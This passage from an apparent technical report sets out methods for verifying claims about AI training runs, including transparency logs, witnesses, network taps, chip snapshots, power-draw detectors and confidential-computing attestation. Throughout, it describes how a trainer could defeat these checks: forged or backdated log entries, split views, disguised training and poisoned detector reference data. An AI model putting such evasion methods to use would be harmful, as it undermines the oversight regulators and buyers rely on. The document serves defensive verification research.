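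The log is small. At 248 bytes per step, a run of 85,000 steps produces about 21 megabytes. If the data order doesn't follow from the seed, the trainer also has to list which documents went into each batch. If the run trains a model of 7 billion weights on 1.8 billion documents, using each once, that list adds 7.2 gigabytes at 4 bytes per document.

The states are far larger than their hashes. With 32-bit numbers for the weights and for Adam's two running averages, each state takes 84 gigabytes, and keeping all 85,000 would take about 7 petabytes. Most trainers would keep a checkpoint every few hundred steps and only the hashes for the rest. Hashing adds little to the training time if the machines share the work. With 256 processors each hashing 1 gigabyte per second, it takes about a third of a second per step, compared with about ten seconds for the step itself if the run lasts ten days.

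Whoever holds all the entries in the chain can change one and recompute every later hash, since computing 85,000 hashes takes less than a second. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that, without further protection, a developer can remove, edit or regenerate logs after training without leaving a trace. It proposes building a Merkle tree over the log entries and publishing the root on a blockchain, where the developer can't overwrite it unnoticed. The root stays the same size however long the log grows. A transparency log serves the same purpose without a blockchain.

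### How a transparency log works

The operator of a transparency log adds entries to the right-hand end of a Merkle tree and never changes the earlier ones. The operator periodically signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root hash and the time. (Log engineers often call a tree head a "checkpoint", but it is unrelated to saved model weights.) *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies two kinds of proof that anyone can check against a tree head.

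An inclusion proof is the membership proof from the dataset example, applied to log entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose a log has four entries and the root $k$, and three more entries arrive. The operator hashes the new entries into a small tree with root $\ell$, and the root of the whole log becomes

$$r_7 = H(k \,\|\, \ell).$$

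Someone who saved $k$ needs only $\ell$ to recompute $r_7$. If the result matches the new signed tree head, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes take a few more hashes, up to $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ for a log of $n$ entries. For 85,000 entries, the limit is 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

A trainer could send every entry to a log that somebody else runs, but it would then depend on an outside service at every step and reveal a good deal about the run to that service. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes that the trainer keep the log on its own machines and publish only the tree heads, at an interval declared in advance. At one per hour, a ten-day run produces 240 tree heads. Anyone can see when one is missing, so the trainer can't stop publishing for a few hours to decide what to write without being noticed. The proposal is an individual's draft, not a standard,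 but it fits private training better than designs that publish every entry.

### Split views and log witnesses

Larkfield could keep two logs, one recording that step 40,000 used licensed text and the other that it used scraped text. It could show the first to a regulator and the second to an investor, and both would receive valid signatures and proofs. Two contradictory tree heads signed with the same key would prove the fraud, but only if the regulator and the investor compared them. Handing the log to another company doesn't help much, since that company could do the same. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can show different views to different people, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

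Log witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness receives each new tree head with a consistency proof from the last one it signed, checks the proof, and adds its own signature only if the new tree extends the old one. Witnessing takes little work because a witness has to store only the latest tree head for each log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but detecting split views takes several. Sigsum (2022), another log project, made the same point on its mailing list, saying that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, not that none exists.

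If users accept tree heads signed by any $q$ of $n$ witnesses, any two groups of $q$ witnesses share at least $2q - n$ members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so a split view requires every shared member to collude. For a fixed $n$, requiring more signatures therefore raises the minimum number of colluders. If users require only two signatures from three witnesses, one colluder can be enough.

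Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a demonstration server that requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Valsorda's organization, Geomys, runs both the server and one of the witnesses. In principle, Geomys could have its witness and one outside witness sign one history, and its witness and the other outside witness sign a different one. That hardly matters for a demonstration, but a trainer that copied the arrangement would get less protection than the two-of-three rule suggests. Requiring signatures from three of four witnesses, with only one run by the trainer, would prevent this. Mih doesn't count a witness run by the log's producer.

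With a looser rule, auditors need more signatures than users do. In Valsorda's example, users accept signatures from any 3 of 10 witnesses. Auditors then need signatures from at least 8, because 7 witnesses might include none of the 3 that a user relied on.

A trainer could use existing public witnesses. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists free ones, including a testing witness the company promises to support until December 2029. Transparency.dev describes 15 dedicated witness devices held by separate custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. A cautious verifier would therefore count them as one witness, or not many more.

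### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT in 2026

Certificate Transparency is the oldest of the three designs and the model for the others. It publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, so that domain owners can spot certificates they never requested. Version 2.0 remains an experimental specification, and log operators have moved to a different design, the Static CT API. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, would stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) reported in *Discussion* that Google's Chrome team was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement for one log of the older kind.

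Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, is the log a trainer is most likely to have used already. *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesign that is cheaper to run and promised to build witnessing into it "soon". Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but has since decided to keep version 1 for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will break compatibility anyway. Version 2 is in production for those who choose it, but it doesn't store attestations, so a trainer that uses it has to keep and distribute its own statements.

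Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes using Rekor to record the signing of finished model files, not the steps of training. *Atlas* (2025) comes closer to logging the run. Its software captures changes in weights and settings during training, signs the record and submits it to an append-only log.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) generalizes Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and a transparency service checks it against a published policy, logs it and returns a signed receipt that anyone can check offline. The statement can consist of a hash, which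 suits a trainer that needs to keep details secret. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes the programming interface, which was still a draft in May 2026.

A trainer could register its tree heads with a SCITT service today, but this has two limitations. The service's log need not list statements in the order the issuer made them, unless the service's policy guarantees it, so the trainer's own chain has to establish the order of steps. An ordinary service also registers a tree head without comparing it with the previous one, so, as Mih points out, the receipt confirms that the tree head existed at a certain time, but not that it continues the same history.

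### False, backdated and invented entries

Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. An entry recording that step 40,000 used a certain batch can still be false, even with 18 hashes and four witnesses backing it.

Certificate logs work despite this because domain owners know which certificates they ordered and can recognize a false entry. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that a log operates correctly from checking that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of the checks and think they have finished. A training log has no obvious equivalent of the domain owner, because the only people who know what the GPUs did at step 40,000 work for the trainer.

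The log is much better evidence against an insider than against the company. If an engineer swaps a batch and the training program logs the batch it actually loaded, the engineer can't remove the entry afterwards, and comparing the log with the committed data order will expose the swap. But a dishonest company controls the program that writes the entries, so it can log the declared batch while training on another.

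It can also write the whole log after the run. If it shared no records outside the organization during the run, a log written a year later, with convincing timestamps and invented crashes, will pass every consistency check. Publishing tree heads during the run limits this. Mih calculates that entries can be backdated by at most the declared interval between tree heads plus the time the witnesses take to respond, which is little more than an hour with hourly tree heads and prompt witnesses.

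A witnessed tree head shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that it was new. Larkfield could train in July with whatever data it liked, then release the log hour by hour in August as if the run were live. To prevent this, the beacon has to affect the computation. If each hour's beacon value decides the order of the next hour's batches, the resulting weights depend on values that nobody knew in July. Copying the current value into each log entry would date only the entry, not the training. With beacon-based ordering, the trainer commits in advance to the dataset and the rule for ordering it, but not to the order itself. *OVIG* fixes every batch before the start, which is simpler to check but lets the trainer compute the whole run ahead of time.

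A trainer could also fill the log with made-up hashes. Hashes look random, so an auditor cannot tell from a hash alone whether it was computed from real weights. To detect this, the auditor waits until the trainer has committed to each tree head, then picks a few steps that the trainer could not have predicted and demands the states behind their hashes, either directly or on a machine that both sides trust. If 5% of the entries have no state behind them, 60 random challenges will hit at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The same 60 challenges would almost certainly miss a single false entry among 85,000.

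The challenges have to come quickly because the saved states take up so much storage. At ten seconds a step, the 7-billion-weight model produces a manageable 30 terabytes of states in an hour, but over 700 in a day. The auditor's choice of steps should also depend on a beacon value published after the tree head. If it depended on the tree head alone, the trainer could keep changing a meaningless field until the challenge fell on steps it could answer.

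Producing the states shows only that they existed. To check that the declared batches led from one to the next, someone has to recompute steps. Even then, *SciCheck* (2026) notes that an adversary can construct a log that passes the checks of Proof-of-Learning, an early replay scheme, with less work than honest training would take. Records from the hardware would narrow the forger's options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could occasionally save a hash of their share of the weights, ideally signed by the chip. A verifier would later test whether the trainer's account is the only feasible one that leads to those weights. The paper estimated that this was one to five years away.

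No log can show that it is the only one, and Mih states that a producer may have a parallel history that it never committed to. Comparing the final logged state with the released weights would catch a simple decoy run. It wouldn't catch a secret run that supplied part of the declared training data. It also wouldn't catch one that produced the initial weights, unless Larkfield has to generate those weights from a seed.

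### What the log reveals

Even a log that contains only hashes reveals information about the run. Each tree head includes the number of entries, so outsiders can track the log's growth to see when the run began, how long a step takes, when the cluster was down and when training finished. A competitor who knows the size of the cluster can use these timings to estimate the compute. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that someone who combines a log with data from neighboring storage systems may work out the order in which a company built and uploaded its files.

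To help hide when runs take place, a trainer could publish a tree head every hour of the year and fill idle periods with dummy entries, so the log grows at a steady rate whether or not a run is in progress. Mih allows for reserved entries of this kind but doesn't define a scheme. The auditor has to be able to tell the dummies from real steps, which is easy if each dummy commits to an agreed marker.

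Commitments to guessable values also need a salt, a long random value that the trainer adds before hashing. A 32-bit random seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, so someone could hash each one and find the match. Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses in the key server for the same reason. Every document in the dataset needs its own salt, because the inclusion proof for one document discloses the hash of its neighbor.

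Salts make it harder to prove that a document is absent. Without them, the trainer could sort the leaves by hash and show the two adjacent leaves that the document's hash would fall between. For the key server, Valsorda uses a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. Sorting a dataset by these values would allow proofs of absence without exposing the neighboring documents to guessing. An auditor would first have to confirm that the trainer had sorted the whole tree correctly, and the proofs would still rule out only exact copies.

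A trainer has to keep its salts and data as carefully as its keys. Valsorda notes that a monitor can't distinguish a server that has lost an old key from one that refuses to reveal a malicious key. Similarly, an auditor can't tell whether a trainer has lost a document or is withholding it. A trainer may also have to delete a document on purpose, for example because a person whose details it contains asks for this. If the trainer destroys the document and its salt but keeps the hash, the published root stays valid and nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the text. But an auditor can no longer check that leaf, so the trainer should log the deletion and the reason for it when it happens.

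## Having an outside party observe the run

Larkfield's log contains only what Larkfield's own software wrote, no matter how many witnesses countersign it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, warn that a trainer could publish consistent commitments for "phantom computations" that its GPUs never performed. An observer is a person or device outside the trainer's control that sees part of the run as it happens. It supplies at least one fact that the trainer didn't write and that the trainer's account must match.

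| Observer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which chips the trainer used, and for how long | Data and code; chips rented or owned elsewhere |
| Auditor on site | Machines, serial numbers, cabling | What the chips calculate |
| Passive device on the network | Messages between machines | Work inside one machine |
| Network card with signed firmware | Messages between machines | Work inside one machine; tampering with the card itself |
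| Logging built into the chip | Samples of the weights in memory | Chips without the logging |
| Power meter | Energy use and its rhythm | Which model, data or code |
| Staff | Whatever they worked on or heard about | What a small group hides from them |

### Cloud providers and auditors on site

Suppose Larkfield had rented its 256 H100s for ten days instead of owning them. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, so the rented chips could have performed no more than

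$$256 \times 864{,}000 \times 10^{15} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about 2.6 times the total Larkfield declared. The provider's billing records therefore support a maximum, though only for these chips, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double it. They don't support a minimum, because the chips may have sat idle or run another job.

Such records would be less useful to a regulator looking for unreported runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that the number of chips in a job can reveal large unreported training runs, because a customer can split one large job into several that look harmless.

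An auditor in the data center can confirm that the machines exist and trace their cables, but can't tell what the training data was by looking at a rack of GPUs. The auditor is most useful for checking other monitoring methods, for example by confirming that a monitoring device covers every cable and that nobody has opened it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing practices from nuclear inspections, such as tamper-evident cameras and checks for hidden rooms during construction.

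### Capturing the traffic between machines

When a training step runs on several machines, they have to exchange intermediate results and gradients. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to hash these messages on the way and later compare them with what the declared step would have sent. They illustrate this with a two-layer network split between two machines. With Larkfield as the trainer, it would work like this:

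1. Larkfield commits to a description of the training step, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor installs a tap, a passive device that copies traffic, on the cable between the machines.
2. The first machine runs a batch through the first layer and sends the output to the second machine. The tap copies the message, removes fields that vary between transmissions, such as packet sequence numbers, and hashes the rest in chunks to form a Merkle tree.
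3. The second machine completes the calculation and sends a gradient back, which the tap also hashes. Both machines update their weights. Larkfield publishes Merkle roots of its own intermediate values.
4. Once Larkfield can no longer change those roots, the auditor picks a step and some positions in a layer's output at random.
5. Larkfield reloads the weights it saved for that step and replays the step. If the original run followed the declared procedure, the replay produces the same bytes, and each chosen number appears at the expected place in the message that the tap hashed.

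In the full design, Larkfield proves the match cryptographically, so the auditor never sees the data or weights. The comparison works only if rerunning the step gives exactly the same result, bit for bit.

If the machines exchange messages at every step, the tap also provides a step count to check against the log, so an observer can detect extra training on the same machines without replaying the run. But the tap doesn't record the computation behind the messages, so a trainer could compute the whole run in advance and send the stored messages through the cables on schedule, unless a randomness beacon decides the order of the batches.

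Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues define two tiers of observer. In Tier 1, the auditor owns the tap, and trust depends on physical control of the device. In Tier 2, the trainer's own network cards compute the hashes, using signed firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) whose identity the auditor can verify. Tier 2 is easier to deploy on existing clusters, but an adversary who can subvert the firmware or the card's supply chain can defeat it. They propose it as a stopgap until Tier 1 devices are available.

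Neither tier covers traffic between GPUs in the same machine, which travels over separate links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Trainers often split each layer of a large model among the GPUs in one machine, and no outside device would record the data those GPUs exchange. A job small enough for one machine could run without sending anything past the tap.

This is still a design, and its creators estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. A Tier 1 tap has to hash at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, but NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card manages about 10 gigabytes per second. Someone also has to work out which bytes in a message correspond to which numbers in the model. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that moves data between GPUs, arranges the data differently depending on its settings and often sends partial sums.

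Mismatches will also occur in honest runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. An auditor therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a device at the edge of the data center that hashes everything entering or leaving. The device, also unbuilt, is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared job. It rewrites packet headers and evens out timing, because either could carry a hidden message. The record of incoming traffic could also help check a claim about training data, but only if the auditor knew what was already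 on the cluster's disks when monitoring began. The device doesn't cover traffic between machines inside the data center.

### Snapshots from inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for chips to log their own training. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The trainer would keep the copy, and the chip would either store a hash of it or sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a trainer that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each pause. For every hash, the trainer would later have to produce a training record that leads to the hashed weights.

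Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its security features, but seldom without leaving marks. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections of randomly chosen chips. Suppose a run used a fraction $q$ of the trainer's chips, and each chip logs $f$ snapshots a day on average. To catch the run with probability $p$ from the last $D$ days of logs, inspectors need to examine about

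$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\big(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fD})\big)}$$

chips. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would keep about 990 H100s fully busy for a month. If the trainer owns 100,000 chips, $q$ is about 1%. With one snapshot every ten days, 95% of the chips involved would log at least one in that month. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 245 inspections a month, or nearly 3,000 a year. For a run 50 times larger, Shavit's figure is only 60 a year.

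The firmware would have to find the weights in memory and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit had no complete solution for either problem.

Chipmakers have since built some of the foundations. NVIDIA and others offer secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing. But according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the monitoring firmware does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state, and point out that manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

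Readings that chips already report are easier to use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses power, temperature and utilization readings from NVIDIA's standard management software. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 98.2% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% for one disguised form of fine-tuning. Another limitation is that the operator controls the chips that produce the readings.

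### Power and other physical readings

A meter on the power cable avoids that dependence. In a typical large run, all the GPUs calculate at once and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls with each step, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center whose operator claimed to be running inference. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The only disguise that worked was to vary the amount of work per step to an extreme degree. In small training experiments, this took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. The method detects a regular cycle, so other jobs with a similar rhythm also trigger it.

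Evidence also comes from real hardware, on a much smaller scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used labeled examples of training and other work to identify training from a GPU's supply current with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used no examples of training. He clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and fitted a detector to recordings of the declared work, which was inference and idling. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

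The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every window of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the detector on ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still flagged almost all of it.

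Power is a poor guide to the total amount of computing. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work is 100 units and honestly costs between 0.8 and 1 joule per unit. A cheat does it for 80 joules, and the verifier has to accept a reading of up to 100. If hidden work costs 0.5 joules per unit, the spare 20 joules pay for 40 units of it. In general,

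$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}},$$

where $C$ stands for amounts of work, $r$ for energy per unit of work, and $\Delta E_0$ for the uncertainty about cooling and other overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare time. From measurements on A100 GPUs, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates that a power reading alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) With every additional restriction in the study, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure falls to 5.9%. These bounds assume that the declared work really ran, which a meter can't confirm.

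Most of this research concerns training that the operator denies. A trainer that openly declares a run could use a power meter to support its log. Heron-7B took 500,000 steps in ten days, or about one every 1.7 seconds, so its power draw should rise and fall at about that rate, and this pattern should stop when the log records a crash. A forged log would have to match those readings, but the meter couldn't distinguish licensed text from scraped text.

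### Staff, and layers of verification

Employees can know things that no device on the cluster records, such as the existence of a second cluster or an earlier stage of training. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's claims, since people can't report a false statement they have never seen. Regular in-person meetings with the verifier would make it harder for an employer to silence employees. A trainer could still limit a secret to a small, carefully chosen group, and fewer people will need to know it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

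Baker and colleagues include whistleblowing in a scheme for verifying agreements between states. The scheme has six "layers": security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own, so that the others still work if one fails. Verification has four parts: checking that declared models came from the declared process, testing whether those models comply with the rules, accounting for all work in known data centers, and finding hidden data centers. A single device rarely covers all four. A power meter, for example, would need someone to replay parts of the declared work and someone else to track chips.

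The report, based partly on 18 expert interviews, concludes that the three staff and intelligence layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Chipmakers and cloud providers might help those states. A company buying a model from Larkfield can reasonably assume that NVIDIA isn't helping Larkfield cheat, so a network card with signed firmware may be good enough for that buyer, even if it wouldn't be for a treaty.

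### Secrecy, cost, collusion and hidden computers

Trainers have good reason to object to a tap, because the traffic between machines can reveal much of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a tap that would release only hashes, computed with a key hidden from the auditor so that the auditor can't use them to test guesses about the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues add an optical splitter on the outgoing cable, so the trainer can copy everything the device sends and check that it contains only the expected hashes. For tests that need the actual data, Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster where the verifier supplies the machines and the trainer guards the room and controls what leaves it. If the traffic between machines is encrypted, the tap records only scrambled data unless the trainer shares the keys.

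Monitoring every data-center chip in the world would take millions of devices. Using one device per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Monitoring a single release is manageable, since Larkfield's run occupies 32 machines with eight GPUs each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put their system's overhead for the trainer at 2% to 10%, mostly from making the steps repeatable and very little from the tap.

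Collusion is harder to rule out. A tap that the trainer secretly controls can hash invented messages, a problem Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave unsolved. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides vet, with inspectors taking apart a random sample of devices. Human observers can also have conflicts of interest, since a trainer usually pays its cloud provider and perhaps its auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations, so that a provider that stays silent comes under suspicion itself. Several unrelated observers also help, because a forged run would have to match the tap's hashes, the power readings and the provider's bills.

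None of them can rule out training on undisclosed computers elsewhere. Shavit proposes tracking specialized chips from the few factories that make them, and Baker and colleagues would add satellite images and suppliers' records. Governments might manage this, although training spread over many small sites would make it harder. A customer with doubts about one model can't do this, and may have to rely on an employee who knows about those computers and is willing to talk.

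## Attesting a training job on one machine with confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor runs a job in an isolated environment and signs a report of the software it loaded there. This provides evidence from the machine itself, whereas network taps and power meters can't record what a program does inside it. Cloud providers offer confidential computing to customers who want to keep their data from the provider's staff. The isolation also stops an administrator from altering a job in progress, which is more useful for training claims. SLSA's Build Level 3 does not provide this protection.

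Confidential computing usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a program called the hypervisor runs it on a physical host. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

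### The processor's report

With TDX, the chain of trust starts with secret values that Intel burns into each processor at the factory. On the same machine, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave derives a signing key from one of these secrets, and Intel's certificates tie that key to a genuine processor. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and firmware hash what they load. The signed report, called a quote, includes these fields:

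| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `MRSEAM` | Hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the host |
| `MRTD` | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, mainly its firmware |
| `RTMR0` to `RTMR3` | Running hashes of what the virtual machine loads afterwards, such as its operating system's kernel |
| `REPORTDATA` | 64 bytes chosen by a program inside the virtual machine |

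The verifier checks the quote's signature and the certificates, then compares the hashes in the quote with the values it expects. This comparison is necessary because a genuine processor also signs accurate reports about malicious software.

A verifier needs a source for the expected values it compares with those in the quote. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of TDX with an NVIDIA H100 on Google Cloud, shows which of these values an outsider can check. The testers built their own system image, calculated one of the `RTMR` values in advance and found the same value in the quote. They could also reproduce the firmware's hash with a tool from Google, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. They found no way for outsiders to rebuild the TDX module and confirm its hash. A verifier therefore has to rely on Intel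 and the cloud provider for these lowest layers.

CENSUS also points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's signing key, so Intel could produce a valid quote with false contents. A company buying a model can probably accept that risk, but a government that suspects another government may not.

### The GPU's report and the encrypted link

The quote doesn't cover the GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100, and in that mode the GPU signs a report too. Much of the system is closed, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed most of the sequence on an H100:

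1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and the hashes of specific firmware.
3. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic between them.
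4. A program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The program then requests a report. The GPU returns 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed with the attestation key. The program checks the signature, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver version, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

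The keys from step 3 protect the link between the processor and the GPU, which runs through parts of the machine that the host controls. The virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU collects it, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The check uses counters, so it fails if the host resends old data.

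The H100 protects this link but doesn't encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes verification.

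A verifier needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that set up the link to the GPU, and a malicious driver could tamper with that setup. The driver is on the virtual machine's disk, so the processor's measurements also have to cover the disk, for example through a Merkle tree, where the system checks each block against the tree's root as it reads the block.

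NVIDIA runs online services that publish the reference values, report revoked certificates and check GPU reports. Intel has a service that, according to its documentation (Intel (2026)), checks the processor's quote itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and returns one signed result. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in each of Larkfield's machines.

### From a report about a machine to a claim about a model

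The evidence so far shows only that a genuine machine started certain software. The `REPORTDATA` field can link this evidence to a model if the measured software fills in the field correctly.

Suppose Pell, the small company that fine-tunes Heron-7B, runs the job in a confidential virtual machine with one GPU. The machine's disk image contains a training program whose source code is public. The program hashes the base weights, the training examples and the settings as it loads them. It trains the model, hashes the new weights and writes all the hashes to a file. Since `REPORTDATA` has room for only two SHA-256 hashes, the program puts the file's hash there and requests a quote.

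A verifier who receives the file and the quote can rebuild the disk image from source and check that its hash matches the measurements. The verifier then knows which program filled in the field, and can check in the source code that the program does so only after training on the inputs it hashed. Together, these checks establish that the hashes are correct, provided the hardware is sound.

This supports four claims about the fine-tuning: which data Pell used, that it used no other data, which code and settings it used, and which weights it started from. The second claim is usually the hardest to support, but it follows from the source code if the program can load only the files it hashes. The verifier has to read that code carefully, because if the program can download a file, load an extension or let Pell's engineers log in, Pell can present a genuine quote with a false claim.

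Pell can prove all this without showing anyone its training examples, because the quote needs only their hash. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a way to restrict where secret data can go. The user sets a policy, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the reports from the virtual machine, the GPU and the running application all match it. A data owner could use this to license a dataset for only one training program.

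Two designs from 2024 had already linked models to hardware reports. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) trained models inside an SGX enclave, an older Intel environment that isolates a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. It replaced Python's function for opening files with one that hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, so the host can't swap the file between hashing and training. It also gave the verifier a list of the claims each enclave may make, so the verifier can reject a claim about training from an enclave built to measure accuracy, for example. Laminator ran only on the CPU, with models of about 12,000 to 14.7 million weights.

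The non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security developed the other design, AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers that records hashes of the software a machine starts. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a proof of concept that tied fine-tuned weights to their code and data. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and nobody outside the project had audited it. A hash identifies the data without showing that it is harmless. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they later concede, more accurately, that the project had yet to address poisoned datasets.

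### PAL\*M: data too large for protected memory

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues explain in *PAL\*M* (2026) that Laminator does not scale to large language models. Training datasets for these models are often too large for protected memory, so the software usually leaves the data on disk and fetches records in random order as needed. The host controls the disk, so it could supply the original records when the program hashes the dataset at the start, then altered ones during training.

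Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every reading order, so they use a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. They turn each record into a large number and multiply the numbers together:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$, $h$ is a hash function whose output is a number, and $q$ is a prime of 2,048 bits. The program needs to keep only the running product.

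Including the record's number in the hash also makes it possible to detect when the host swaps records. Suppose the program asks for record 3 and later for record 7, and the host returns each in place of the other. If the program hashed only the contents, the product would be the same even though the host had changed the training order. With the number included, the program computes $h(d_7 \,\|\, 3)$ and $h(d_3 \,\|\, 7)$, neither of which is a factor in the correct product.

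The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. The comparison comes at the end, so a mismatch shows that the host tampered with the data but not which record it changed. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree when the program reads only part of the data. If a trainer has already published an ordinary hash or a Merkle root of its dataset, a separate attested job can read the data once and certify that the published value describes the same records as the value this method uses.

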